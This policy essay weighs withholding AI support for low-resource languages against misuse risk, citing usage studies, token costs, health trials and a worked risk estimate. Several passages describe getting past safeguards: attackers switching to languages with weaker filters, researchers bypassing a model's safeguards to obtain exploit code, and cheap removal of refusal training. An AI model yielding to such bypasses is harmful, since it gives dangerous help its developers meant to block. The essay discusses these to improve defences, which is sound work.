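A Soviet publisher of books on railways brought out a Russian translation of the Smyth Report in 1946. Two years later, the physicist Arnold Kramish compared it with the American editions and found that somebody on the Soviet side had read them very closely. *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»* ("Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report"), an essay reposted by voiks, describes one example. An early American edition contained a sentence that officials had considered a borderline secret, and the later Princeton edition left it out. The Russian translation mostly followed the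 Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word. Anyone who compared the two American editions could see what the Americans regretted publishing, so the deletion may have drawn attention to the secret.

The Russian translation of Smyth's report is unlikely to explain the first Soviet atomic test, which took place in August 1949, three years after the translation appeared. Time's *Science: Russian Manhattan Project*, an article about a RAND study, reports that Leningrad had continental Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for research on atomic nuclei, before 1940, and that the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940. The German invasion interrupted the work until 1943. Soviet spies had also sent home far more detailed information than Smyth's report contained. Some of the project's physicists could read English, so they did not have to wait for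 a Russian edition.

The people who gained most from the translation were probably Russians outside the project who could not read English or obtain an American copy. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, later a famous novelist, read the report as a prisoner and gave a talk about it to his cellmates in Moscow in 1946. He had a degree in mathematics and physics, so he could follow it well. But like nearly all of the translation's new readers, he had no uranium, so reading it brought him no closer to having a bomb.

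This supports the view that language rarely holds back a capable organisation, but it is weaker evidence about individuals and AI. Smyth and the officials who checked his text decided in advance what every reader would learn, and the book, unlike a chatbot, could not help a reader who got stuck. The Soviet project was also a single enormous effort that already had its experts. Translation seems to have mattered much more to Japan's many manufacturers in the 1880s.

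## What people lose when models fail in their language

Deciding whether the risk of misuse justifies a restriction as broad as leaving Hausa out of an AI model also requires estimating what Hausa speakers would lose. People whose languages models handle badly seem to use AI less, and organisations pay more to serve them. It is less certain that AI in their own language would make them healthier or better off, because most trials have used English or have not compared languages.

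### How much language reduces AI use

Misra and colleagues at Microsoft tried to find out whether some countries use AI less because of their languages or because they are poor. They started from Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and economies. In 2025 the average share was 9.9% where the dominant language is low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere.

That difference is weak evidence about the effect of language, because Burundi and France differ in many other ways. Misra and colleagues therefore accounted for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. Their main regression gave more weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource-language countries in these respects. It predicted that 12.1% of people in the low-resource-language countries would use AI if their dominant language had more data, compared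 with an observed 10.0%.

Misra and colleagues call this a shortfall of about 20%. They divide the gap of 2.1 percentage points by the observed 10.0%, which gives 21%. Dividing by the expected 12.1% shows that these countries have 17% fewer AI users than expected. The gap is less than a fifth of the raw difference of 11.4 points, so income, infrastructure and age seem to matter much more than language.

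The 21% estimate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 4% to 38%, and Misra and colleagues could not rule out zero with two of the four statistical methods they tried. After weighting, the comparison countries provide only about as much information as 21 equally weighted ones.

The estimate could also be biased in either direction. The regression leaves out education and literacy. If low-resource-language countries have less schooling than other countries with similar incomes, some of the apparent effect of language is due to schooling. Classifying countries by their dominant national language probably biases the estimate the other way. This method counts Chad as high-resource, and including such countries in the comparison group may hide part of the effect of language. Misra and colleagues got similar or larger estimates when they classified countries differently. Having a low-resource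 language probably does reduce AI use, but perhaps only slightly.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined which languages 54,841 regular users of Microsoft's free chatbot chose in 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the share of the population that knows English, and African languages hardly appeared at all. Some users may have switched to English because the chatbot worked better in it. Others may have been educated people who would have used English anyway, while people who knew no English stayed away. Only the people who stayed away lost access altogether, and data on users cannot show how many of them there were.

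In two-thirds of the countries, most people used the chatbot mainly for schooling, and this use was more common in poorer countries. If people who don't know English would have used it the same way, they mainly missed help with studying.

Both studies used data from before the best models scored nearly as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English. If poor quality was keeping people away, use of the models in those two languages should now be growing faster than in languages where they have improved less. Daepp and Slaughter suggest testing this by treating the release of better models as a natural experiment.

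### What African languages cost to process

AI companies charge software developers by the token. A common English word is usually one token, but a word in a language that is rare in the system's training data may break into many. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured this for 20 African languages. The table compares English with Amharic on GPT-5, for a service in which the user and the model each write 1,000 words. It uses Somide's prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

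| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.22 | 8.97 |
| Tokens per exchange | 2,440 | 17,940 |
| Cost per exchange | 1.5 cents | 11.2 cents |
| Yearly cost of a million exchanges a month | $183,000 | $1,345,000 |
| Words the model can consider at once (128,000 tokens) | 105,000 | 14,000 |

A model writes one token at a time, so the Amharic answer would also take about 7.4 times as long. Somide calculated this delay from the token counts and did not time any answers.

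Amharic is an extreme case because of its script. On the same model, Hausa costs 1.35 times as much as English, Swahili 1.54 times and Yoruba 1.85 times. The method exaggerates some differences because it assumes that every language needs the same number of words. Somide acknowledges that languages such as Swahili and Zulu can express an English clause in one word. If an Amharic speaker needed only 750 words to say what takes 1,000 in English, the true ratio would be about 5.5.

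Token counts from real answers suggest a smaller penalty for at least one language. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that models used an average of 1,173 tokens to answer health questions in Kinyarwanda, 30% more than the 905 they used in English. Somide's figure for Kinyarwanda on GPT-5 is 88%. This is only a rough check, because the answers were not exact translations and came from several models.

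Developers can avoid much of the cost by choosing a different model. Google's Gemma 4 has a larger vocabulary with better coverage of the Amharic script, which reduces the ratio from 7.4 to about 2.5. The cost falls on organizations that want to run an Amharic service, such as a hospital or bank, and not on people who ask a free chatbot an occasional question.

### Health advice

Rutunda and colleagues also provide the most encouraging evidence that AI can be useful in a low-resource language. They collected 5,609 questions recorded in Kinyarwanda from 101 Rwandan community health workers, who treat patients after fairly narrow training. Local doctors and nurses answered the questions, as did five AI models. Experts scored about 500 sets of answers from 1 to 5 on measures such as whether an answer left out important information.

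All the models beat the clinicians in English. The best, Gemini 2, scored 0.83 points higher than the doctors on average. In Kinyarwanda one model produced nothing usable, but the other four lost only 0.15 points on average and still beat the clinicians. An AI answer cost less than half a cent, while the study paid a nurse $3.80 for each answer.

These conditions favored the models, since nurses had rejected unclear questions, linguists had corrected the transcripts, and the experts seemed to like the models' longer answers. The charity GiveDirectly got worse results when it offered a chatbot to people receiving cash grants in rural Rwanda. Its report, *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, describes support for Kinyarwanda as inconsistent and often poor. Voice messages, the natural choice for people with limited literacy, were slow and unreliable.

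Good answers also do not guarantee healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that compared 52 clinicians who had an AI assistant with 51 who did not. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

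The assistant did improve diagnoses and treatment plans in the patients' notes. The problem may have been partly that clinicians ignored it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed fewer than 20% in full. The trial did not compare languages, so it does not show whether advice in Swahili would have worked better.

Other health studies have used only English. According to allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa*, a chatbot that answered questions about COVID-19 vaccines in Kenya and Nigeria made users 4–5% more willing to be vaccinated. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, also ran in English. Lebese and Tsibolane's *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026) found that most of the chatbots they reviewed still have English-language designs.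 Studies of benefits therefore leave out people who could use AI only in another language, as the uplift trials do.

### Farming and schools

Farming services are more likely to use local languages, but most of the evidence so far is about how many people use them. India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot, which works in several languages, has resolved more than 8.2 million farmers' queries about government payments, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. In a survey reported by the nonprofit Digital Green, 70% of farmers said they had applied advice from its chatbot, FarmerChat, within 30 days. The survey had no comparison group, and following advice does not always improve a harvest.

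Two trials will provide better evidence by measuring whether farmers produce more. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a randomised trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages that will run until March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a trial in 317 villages that will end in December 2027.

In education, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Classes that used Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The trial compared lessons with and without Gemini, so it shows that AI can help students in a poor country, but not how much their own language would add. A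 World Bank trial in Nigeria used ChatGPT to teach English itself.

Access to AI does not always help. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a randomised study in Kenya, found that AI advice had no detectable average effect on small businesses' revenues and profits.

Even trials of services in local languages rarely isolate the effect of language. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* describes a trial of PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women in Kenya. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, says women can choose Swahili, English or Twi. Only women at some clinics received an invitation to join. Those who joined got reminders, a helpdesk and a choice of language together, so the trial cannot show how much the choice of language mattered.

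The closest thing to a direct test is a 2018 experiment that did not involve AI. Precision Development ran it with 97,091 Kenyan farmers who used a text-message advice service, and let some of them switch between English and Swahili. Of those with the option, 22% switched. The option made farmers more likely to finish registering on the first day, but it did not increase their later use of the service. Most of these farmers could probably manage in either language, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who can use only one.

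The benefits of local-language AI are therefore plausible but mostly unmeasured. This lack of evidence is a weak reason to withhold it, since companies released chatbots to English speakers without first running trials of their effects on health or income.

### Protection against outbreaks and fraud

Some of the benefits of access also reduce the harm from misuse. A village health worker may be the first person to see an unusual illness, whether it began naturally or in a laboratory. The questions that Rutunda and colleagues collected included 56 about responding to epidemics. In *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response*, health workers in Malawi thought their country's COVID-19 chatbot was worth keeping for future outbreaks. It worked only in Chichewa and English, so it was less useful to speakers of Malawi's other languages. Neither study measured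 whether a chatbot helps anyone detect or contain an outbreak sooner.

Speakers of low-resource languages are also often the victims of misuse, as the Kinyarwanda speakers in the Wrong Number case were. Withholding models fluent in Kinyarwanda would make work harder for both that gang and the people trying to stop it, but it would probably hurt the defenders more. A gang can pay someone to translate one message and send it to thousands of people, whereas a spam filter has to check every message and a moderator has to judge each post in context.

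Network administrators have similar needs. Someone who protects a hospital's computers in Kano may have to understand a technical warning quickly and explain it to staff who speak only Hausa. No public study appears to have measured how much a model's fluency in a low-resource language helps these administrators, so the benefit is still inferred from the work they do.

Daepp and Slaughter warn that as more people use AI in languages with weaker safeguards, those people may also suffer more harm from it.

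### Who should bear the burden

Supporters of equal access argue that nobody chooses their first language, so a mother who speaks Hausa has as strong a claim to a clear explanation of her child's medicine as one who speaks English. Many adults have neither the time nor the good teaching they would need to learn English. Daepp and Slaughter caution against treating the language gap as a lack of skill, because that makes users responsible for a problem that developers can fix.

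Deliberately excluding a language is harder to defend than neglecting it. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat writing for the policy institute CEPA, blames the language gap on a market that rewards investment in a few dominant languages. A company that neglects a small language has spent its money elsewhere, but one that blocks Hausa for safety chooses to withhold a working product from Hausa speakers, who could fairly object that they had done nothing to deserve it.

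Almost all the people who lose out have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, a model newly served 100 million people, among whom language had been holding back between 0.1 and 0.6 potential attackers. Withholding support for the language would leave at least 167 million people without it for each attacker held back. Most people would reject such a ratio in ordinary crime prevention, just as they would oppose closing every school in a region because one pupil might someday use chemistry to hurt someone.

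The reply is that a catastrophe differs from ordinary crime because a pandemic would kill people all over the world. Most of them would gain nothing from an AI model in Hausa and never agreed to the risk, and fairness to them matters too. If the possible harm is large enough, it may be right to ask one group to give up a benefit even though its members are innocent and others give up nothing.

How large it must be depends on what the group would lose. In the earlier example, an attack that would kill a million people adds an expected one to six deaths for every 100,000 people newly served. If better health advice saved more lives than that among them, access would save lives overall, even without counting its other benefits. An effect that large is plausible, but no trial has shown it. The Kenyan clinical trial recorded only six deaths among more than 9,000 patients, so it was much too small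 to detect such an effect.

If an attack would kill 100 million people, the break-even point rises to between 100 and 600 lives saved per 100,000 people served. Better advice might not save that many, so the case for restriction becomes much stronger. People may disagree about withholding a language because they disagree about whether AI could help one person cause a disaster on that scale.

Even then, the argument from catastrophic risk has to meet two further conditions. It has to apply to everyone who poses a similar risk, and on the same invented numbers, English speakers pose a larger one. The restriction also has to be necessary. In the earlier example, raising Hausa safeguards to the English standard removed three-quarters of the risk from new users without taking anything away from the rest. Only the remaining quarter could then justify withholding the language.

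### Whether language can stand in for risk

Societies sometimes burden a group because a few of its members are dangerous. Insurers charge young drivers more, including the careful ones. Many people accept this because young drivers crash more often, the extra charge is limited, and everyone is young for a time. None of these reasons applies to restricting AI support for Hausa. There is no evidence that Hausa speakers are more likely than English speakers to want to cause mass harm, the restriction would remove a whole service, and most people keep their first language for life.

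Language predicts how much other help a person can get. But the people held back by their language mostly lack the training for a difficult attack, so a language restriction would mostly stop people who pose little danger and miss most of those who pose more.

A person's request is a much better guide to misuse than their language. Suppose a filter for dangerous requests affects one in 10,000 of the 100 million new users and stops half of the 0.6 potential attackers. It would inconvenience about 33,000 people for each attacker it stopped, compared with 167 million if the developer withheld the language. Someone blocked by mistake would usually lose one answer and could still ask about anything else. These numbers are invented, but a filter would have to be extraordinarily bad to burden as many people as a ban on the language.

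Language is also closely tied to ethnicity and nationality. A rule against Pashto would affect almost only Pashtuns, whatever the developer intended, and would suggest that they are dangerous as a people. It could also give governments a precedent for blocking minority languages in the name of security.

Language can predict one risk fairly well, the chance that a safeguard will fail. If, in tests, a filter misses many more dangerous biology questions in Hausa than in English, a developer has a good reason to be stricter about those questions in Hausa until the filter improves. The limit would be based on a measured fault in the product, and it would apply equally to an English speaker who switched to Hausa. That fault would not justify refusing to explain a prescription in Hausa.

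## Ways to widen access while limiting misuse

A developer whose safeguards are weak in Hausa has options besides withholding support for the language. The table compares five choices for developers and governments, who can combine most of them.

| Choice | Whom it mainly stops | Whom it burdens | What open-weight models do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold or delay the language | People who know no language that AI handles well | All such people, nearly all of them harmless | Defeat it once one works well in the language |
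| Release only after safety tests in the language | People who switch languages, and some new misusers | Speakers, who have to wait | Weaken it, because others can retrain a model after its tests |
| Restrict hazardous topics in every language | Misusers in any language | People with legitimate questions that look dangerous | Defeat monitoring and weaken refusals, but do less to filtered training data |
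| Give vetted professionals wider access | People without recognised credentials | Professionals who cannot prove who they are | Weaken it as they catch up with restricted models |
| Control materials and services | Anyone who needs them, with or without AI | Legitimate buyers | Have little effect |

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research group GovAI, sorts current practice into five safeguards. Developers filter hazardous text out of training data, train the finished model to behave safely, monitor its use, control who gets access, and test it before release, but the report does not list withholding support for a language as a safeguard.

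### Withholding or delaying a language

Withholding AI support for a language affects only people who can't use another supported language. A Hausa speaker who also reads French can ask in French, and one who doesn't can try another company's model. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Canadian company Cohere launched open-weight models that cover more than 70 languages and can run on a user's own device, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026). Once a capable open-weight model handles a language, blocking that language in a commercial product mainly hurts people who can't set up a model themselves, few of whom are likely to have the training for a serious attack.

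Delaying support for a language only postpones the risk unless the developer uses the time to fix a fault, such as a weak filter. Before a delay, the developer should therefore name the fault, choose a test that will show when it is fixed, and set an end date. Without an end date, speakers of a language that brings in little revenue could wait years for support.

### A restriction by nationality

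No government appears to have ordered a company to withhold support for a language, but in June 2026 the US government restricted access to two AI models by nationality. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

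On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to two of its models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

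Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. But if its comparison is right, the order left the same help available to anyone willing to use a different model.

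The government let a group of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it remained unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals. The filter Anthropic described targets a behaviour and applies to users of every nationality.

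A language block would be easier to enforce than the June order because software can recognise Hausa, though imperfectly, without passport checks. But it would be just as indirect. The June order cut off hundreds of millions of people because of something the model did, and a filter for that behaviour was ready in under three weeks.

Companies may be better prepared to carry out the next such order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises them to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a company could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. The order might then last longer, because fewer American customers would press to end it.

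A clinic that relied on Fable 5 in June could not control whether it was turned on or off. People outside the United States had already worried about this kind of dependence. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, told the February summit that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button".

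### Testing a language before release

No developer can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers of coverage. Languages in the first tier would get full tests. Developers would choose them by number of speakers, the presence of people who might pose a threat, variety of scripts and language families, and available resources. Languages in the second tier would get basic tests. The third tier, for low-resource languages, would set a minimum level of safety and direct research to where it is most needed. When testing deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, the Forum wants developers to cover more languages than these tiers would otherwise require, because an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it.

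That last recommendation accounts for the difference between new users and language switchers. The number of new users depends on how many people speak a language, so a full uplift study makes more sense for Hausa than for Inuktitut. Switchers will look for the language with the weakest safeguards, so every supported language needs at least a short safeguard test.

The first-tier criteria could leave out some of the languages that most need attention. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, but a developer who gives most weight to available resources would put it in the third tier. Developers can reasonably consider the presence of possible attackers when deciding which language to test first, but using it to decide who gets access would unfairly penalise a whole population for the armed groups that live among it.

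The Forum warns about secrecy, export rules and a shortage of native-speaking experts, and these problems also make each other worse. Sensitive questions could leak through each additional translator, translation service or grading platform, and export rules may exclude some of the few people with the right skills. For example, a virologist in Kano could be the ideal person to write a Hausa test but not be allowed to see the English one.

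Developers could partly avoid this problem by dividing the work. A native speaker with no scientific training can write general requests that contain no hazardous detail, and can tell whether the model refused them. An expert would need to review only the answers that were not refusals, and could read them in a translation made on the developer's own computers. This would test refusals and filters, but a study of uplift would still need more expertise.

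Such a test does not need to be large. By the formula given earlier for uplift trials, a developer needs about 73 requests in each language to detect a difference between a 5% failure rate in English and a 20% rate in Hausa, and about 430 if the rates are 5% and 10%. The requests have to be varied, because 73 versions of one question would reveal little about other subjects. A small team could probably write and grade a few hundred requests in weeks, so the need for testing does not justify a year's delay.

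For an open-weight model, these tests have to be done before release, because the developer can't recall the copies. The tests cover only the version tested. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight model policy, reports that well-meaning users can bypass a model's safeguards by accident and that current tests often miss this. A university that adapts a model for Hausa should therefore test its own version, and the original developer could help by publishing test requests that contain nothing hazardous.

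### The New Delhi commitments

Leading developers have promised to do more testing in neglected languages. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced their pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group names 11 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam and Soket. The list may be incomplete, because Vaishnaw called 12 people to the stage, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

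The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments consist of two voluntary commitments. Under the first, companies will publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use AI by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. The second covers tests across languages, cultures and real uses. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages, but will remain free to choose their own tools and methods. News accounts of the pledge mention no minimum number of languages or penalty for doing nothing.

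The second commitment is mainly about whether AI works well for people. A company could keep it by testing a model's Hausa answers about crops and prescriptions without testing how it responds to dangerous requests. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that many risks discussed at the summit, including risks to national security, "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and hoped the commitments would lead to binding international agreements.

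It is unclear how much testing the companies have added since. At the summit, Anthropic announced work on local tests with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, three organisations active in India. The Frontier Model Forum's July guidance on multilingual tests mentions the commitments and addresses misuse more directly than they do.

The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which publishes developers' accounts of their own safety practices. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will go into its next review. The policy institute Brookings found that the framework's flexible format makes reports hard to compare, and called for stronger checks on their contents. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to protect independent testers from legal threats. Results for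 each language would be the most useful addition, because an average over 40 languages can hide a complete failure in one.

### Restricting hazardous topics in every language

A developer can support a language fully and still restrict a few dangerous subjects in all languages. Filtering the training data is the available method that depends least on the language a user writes in. Models carry knowledge from one language to another, so a model that never learned a dangerous method in English is less likely to explain it in Yoruba. But the filter has to recognise hazardous documents in every language of the training data, because one that works only in English would miss technical knowledge that exists mainly in other languages.

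Filtering also gives some protection after a model's parameters become public, because every copy lacks the filtered knowledge. Someone could restore it by training the model on the right documents, but a person who has those documents has less need of the model. Unlearning, which removes knowledge a model has already learned, is less certain. *Beyond the Binary* says researchers still do not know whether unlearning can survive deliberate retraining.

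Refusal training is much easier to remove. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an older article, cites a study in which researchers removed the safety training from several Llama models for less than $200. Account monitoring does not cover downloaded copies.

Filters and monitoring can limit misuse much more when a model runs on a company's own servers, though they have some downsides for honest users. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. It also required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that staff could investigate attacks. A cautious filter that handles Hausa poorly would mistakenly block more Hausa questions.

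One feature of Fable 5 could make such mistakes less harmful. When its new filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, receives it and can still answer. A developer could do the same with biology questions that are hard to classify in a newly added language, so a nurse who asked about an infection would get a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal.

After the June order, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began to draft a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. Under the draft, severity depends on how much new capability the bypass gives, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes and how easy it is to find. A language in which the safeguards mostly fail could score high on the last three, because the failure might affect many subjects, take no special skill to exploit and be easy to discover. The score for new capability would rise as the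 model became fluent in that language. Companies should therefore treat a failure across a whole language as a serious product fault, even if few customers speak it.

None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that technical safeguards do not prevent harmful behaviour in every context, and that there is little evidence of how well they work in everyday use. Developers also differ widely in how much they disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) says the field is still at an early stage.

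### Wider access for vetted professionals

Strict filters particularly hinder people whose jobs involve dangerous subjects, such as virologists and network administrators. Developers can give them a less restricted model after checking who they are. Mythos 5 worked this way from the start. Fortune (2026) reports that when the government eased its order in June, it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

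Vetting stops people who have no recognised employer or reason for access. It does little to stop a trained insider, like the biodefence researcher whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters. Its value also shrinks as open-weight models catch up with restricted ones.

Vetting probably does not work fairly outside rich countries. No public account of these programmes appears to explain how a company would check a laboratory in Niamey, Niger. A large American firm has a public record, a legal department and contacts the developer already knows, while a small laboratory there may have registration papers in French, a free email address and no such contacts. Most of the laboratory's scientists will have trained in a major language, so the obstacle is mainly paperwork and distance rather than language. In June, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still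 negotiating access for international partners.

Developers could accept vetting of applicants by institutions that know them, such as national public health institutes or university associations. This would help many laboratories, but a government that controlled the vetting could shut out its critics or a minority. Applicants therefore need more than one route to approval and a way to appeal. Developers could also publish how many people apply from each country, how many they accept and how long decisions take. If a company accepts 90% of applications from American hospitals and 20% from Nigerian ones, it should find out whether the Nigerian hospitals are riskier or just harder to check.

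### Controlling materials and services

Governments can limit misuse without restricting chatbots by controlling the things an attacker has to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends measures across society to complement technical safeguards. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned what to buy from a Hausa chatbot, an open-weight model or an English textbook.

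Uplift trials support this approach for biology. AI helped people much less with laboratory work than with written tasks, and controls make it harder to equip a laboratory in secret.

Controls on dangerous materials burden legitimate buyers, who may face forms, delays and refusals. Laboratories in developing countries tend to bear more of this burden, as the dispute over export controls showed. Controls also have to exist where the attacker is. If a language's speakers live in a country with poor controls, helping it improve them would help protect people from all attackers there, including those who read English.

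This approach suits some crimes better than others. A fraudster needs a way to collect money, so banks and mobile payment companies can stop a fraud even if no chatbot filter would recognise it. A cyberattack may need only a laptop and an internet connection. The nearest equivalent for cyberattacks is to repair vulnerable software quickly, which administrators can do sooner if they get warnings in a language they read well.

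### A language with 20 million speakers

Suppose a developer's next model will be fluent in a language with 20 million speakers, and the developer must decide whether to offer it. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a way to approach such a decision. The developer has testers try to defeat the safeguards and estimates how much effort that takes. It then puts the estimate into a model of uplift to judge how much risk the product would add. The version below is much simpler and uses the invented rates from earlier sections.

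If one in a million of the language's 20 million speakers intends grave harm, that is 20 people. If 1% of those have the training and means, the expected number is 0.2. Language holds back between 10% and 60% of trained people, so the expected number whom the model could newly enable is between 0.02 and 0.12.

The developer then tests the safeguards and finds that they fail for 20% of dangerous requests in the new language and 5% in English. The developer also has to consider people who already use the model, because they could switch to the new language. If one in ten of the 15 English-speaking potential attackers in the earlier example did so, an average of 0.225 more of them would get help.

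The last column of the table assumes that dangerous help raises a trained person's chance of success by one percentage point and that a successful attack would kill a million people.

| Decision | New users who get dangerous help | Added by people who switch languages | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the language | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release at once | 0.004–0.024 | 0.225 | 2,290–2,490 |
| Release once safeguards match English | 0.001–0.006 | 0 | 10–60 |

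On these numbers, releasing the language immediately would be a serious mistake. At least 90% of the added risk would come from people who already had access and would switch to the new language for its weaker safeguards. The risk they add does not depend on how many people speak the language, so a language with 200,000 speakers and equally weak safeguards would attract the same people while benefiting far fewer. If another supported language were already just as weak, they would gain nothing by switching to the new one, and expected deaths from an immediate release would fall to between 40 and 240. Repairing the safeguards in that other language would then be more urgent for the developer.

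Once safeguards in the new language match those in English, access would need to save only 10 to 60 lives among 20 million people to outweigh the expected deaths from misuse. Better health advice could plausibly do that, although no trial has shown it. If an attack would kill 100 million people, access would need to save 1,000 to 6,000 lives, which is much less certain. But at the same rates, English support gives dangerous help to an expected 0.75 people, at least 125 times as many as the new language would add. A developer who finds the new language's risk intolerable should start by restricting the dangerous subjects in English.

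While the developer improves the safeguards, releasing the language at once with a very cautious filter on hazardous subjects is better than delaying it, provided that tests show the filter brings failures down to 5%. Suppose the work takes three months and two million people would use the language in that time. A full delay would leave all of them without support in that language. If each user asked one harmless health or science question a week and the filter wrongly blocked 5% of these, it would block 100,000 harmless questions weekly. That is a real loss, but a weaker model could answer many of them, and users would lose nothing on other subjects.

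The case for release would be stronger if a competing open-weight model already worked well in the language, because blocking the language would then stop fewer people than the table implies. The developer would need to be more careful if it planned to publish its own model's parameters, because it could not add a filter to copies that people had already downloaded. It should therefore remove the most hazardous material from the training data and finish the safety tests before publishing them.

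The developer should decide separately how to limit fraud. At the invented rates used earlier, supporting the language would let about 600 more people defraud foreigners. Refusals would stop few of them, because a request to translate a friendly message looks the same whoever sends it. The developer would do better to watch for accounts that send similar messages to many strangers, and to share what it finds with payment companies.

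The developer should also decide before release how local doctors and laboratories can apply for wider access when the cautious filter blocks their work. It will need staff who can read the applications.
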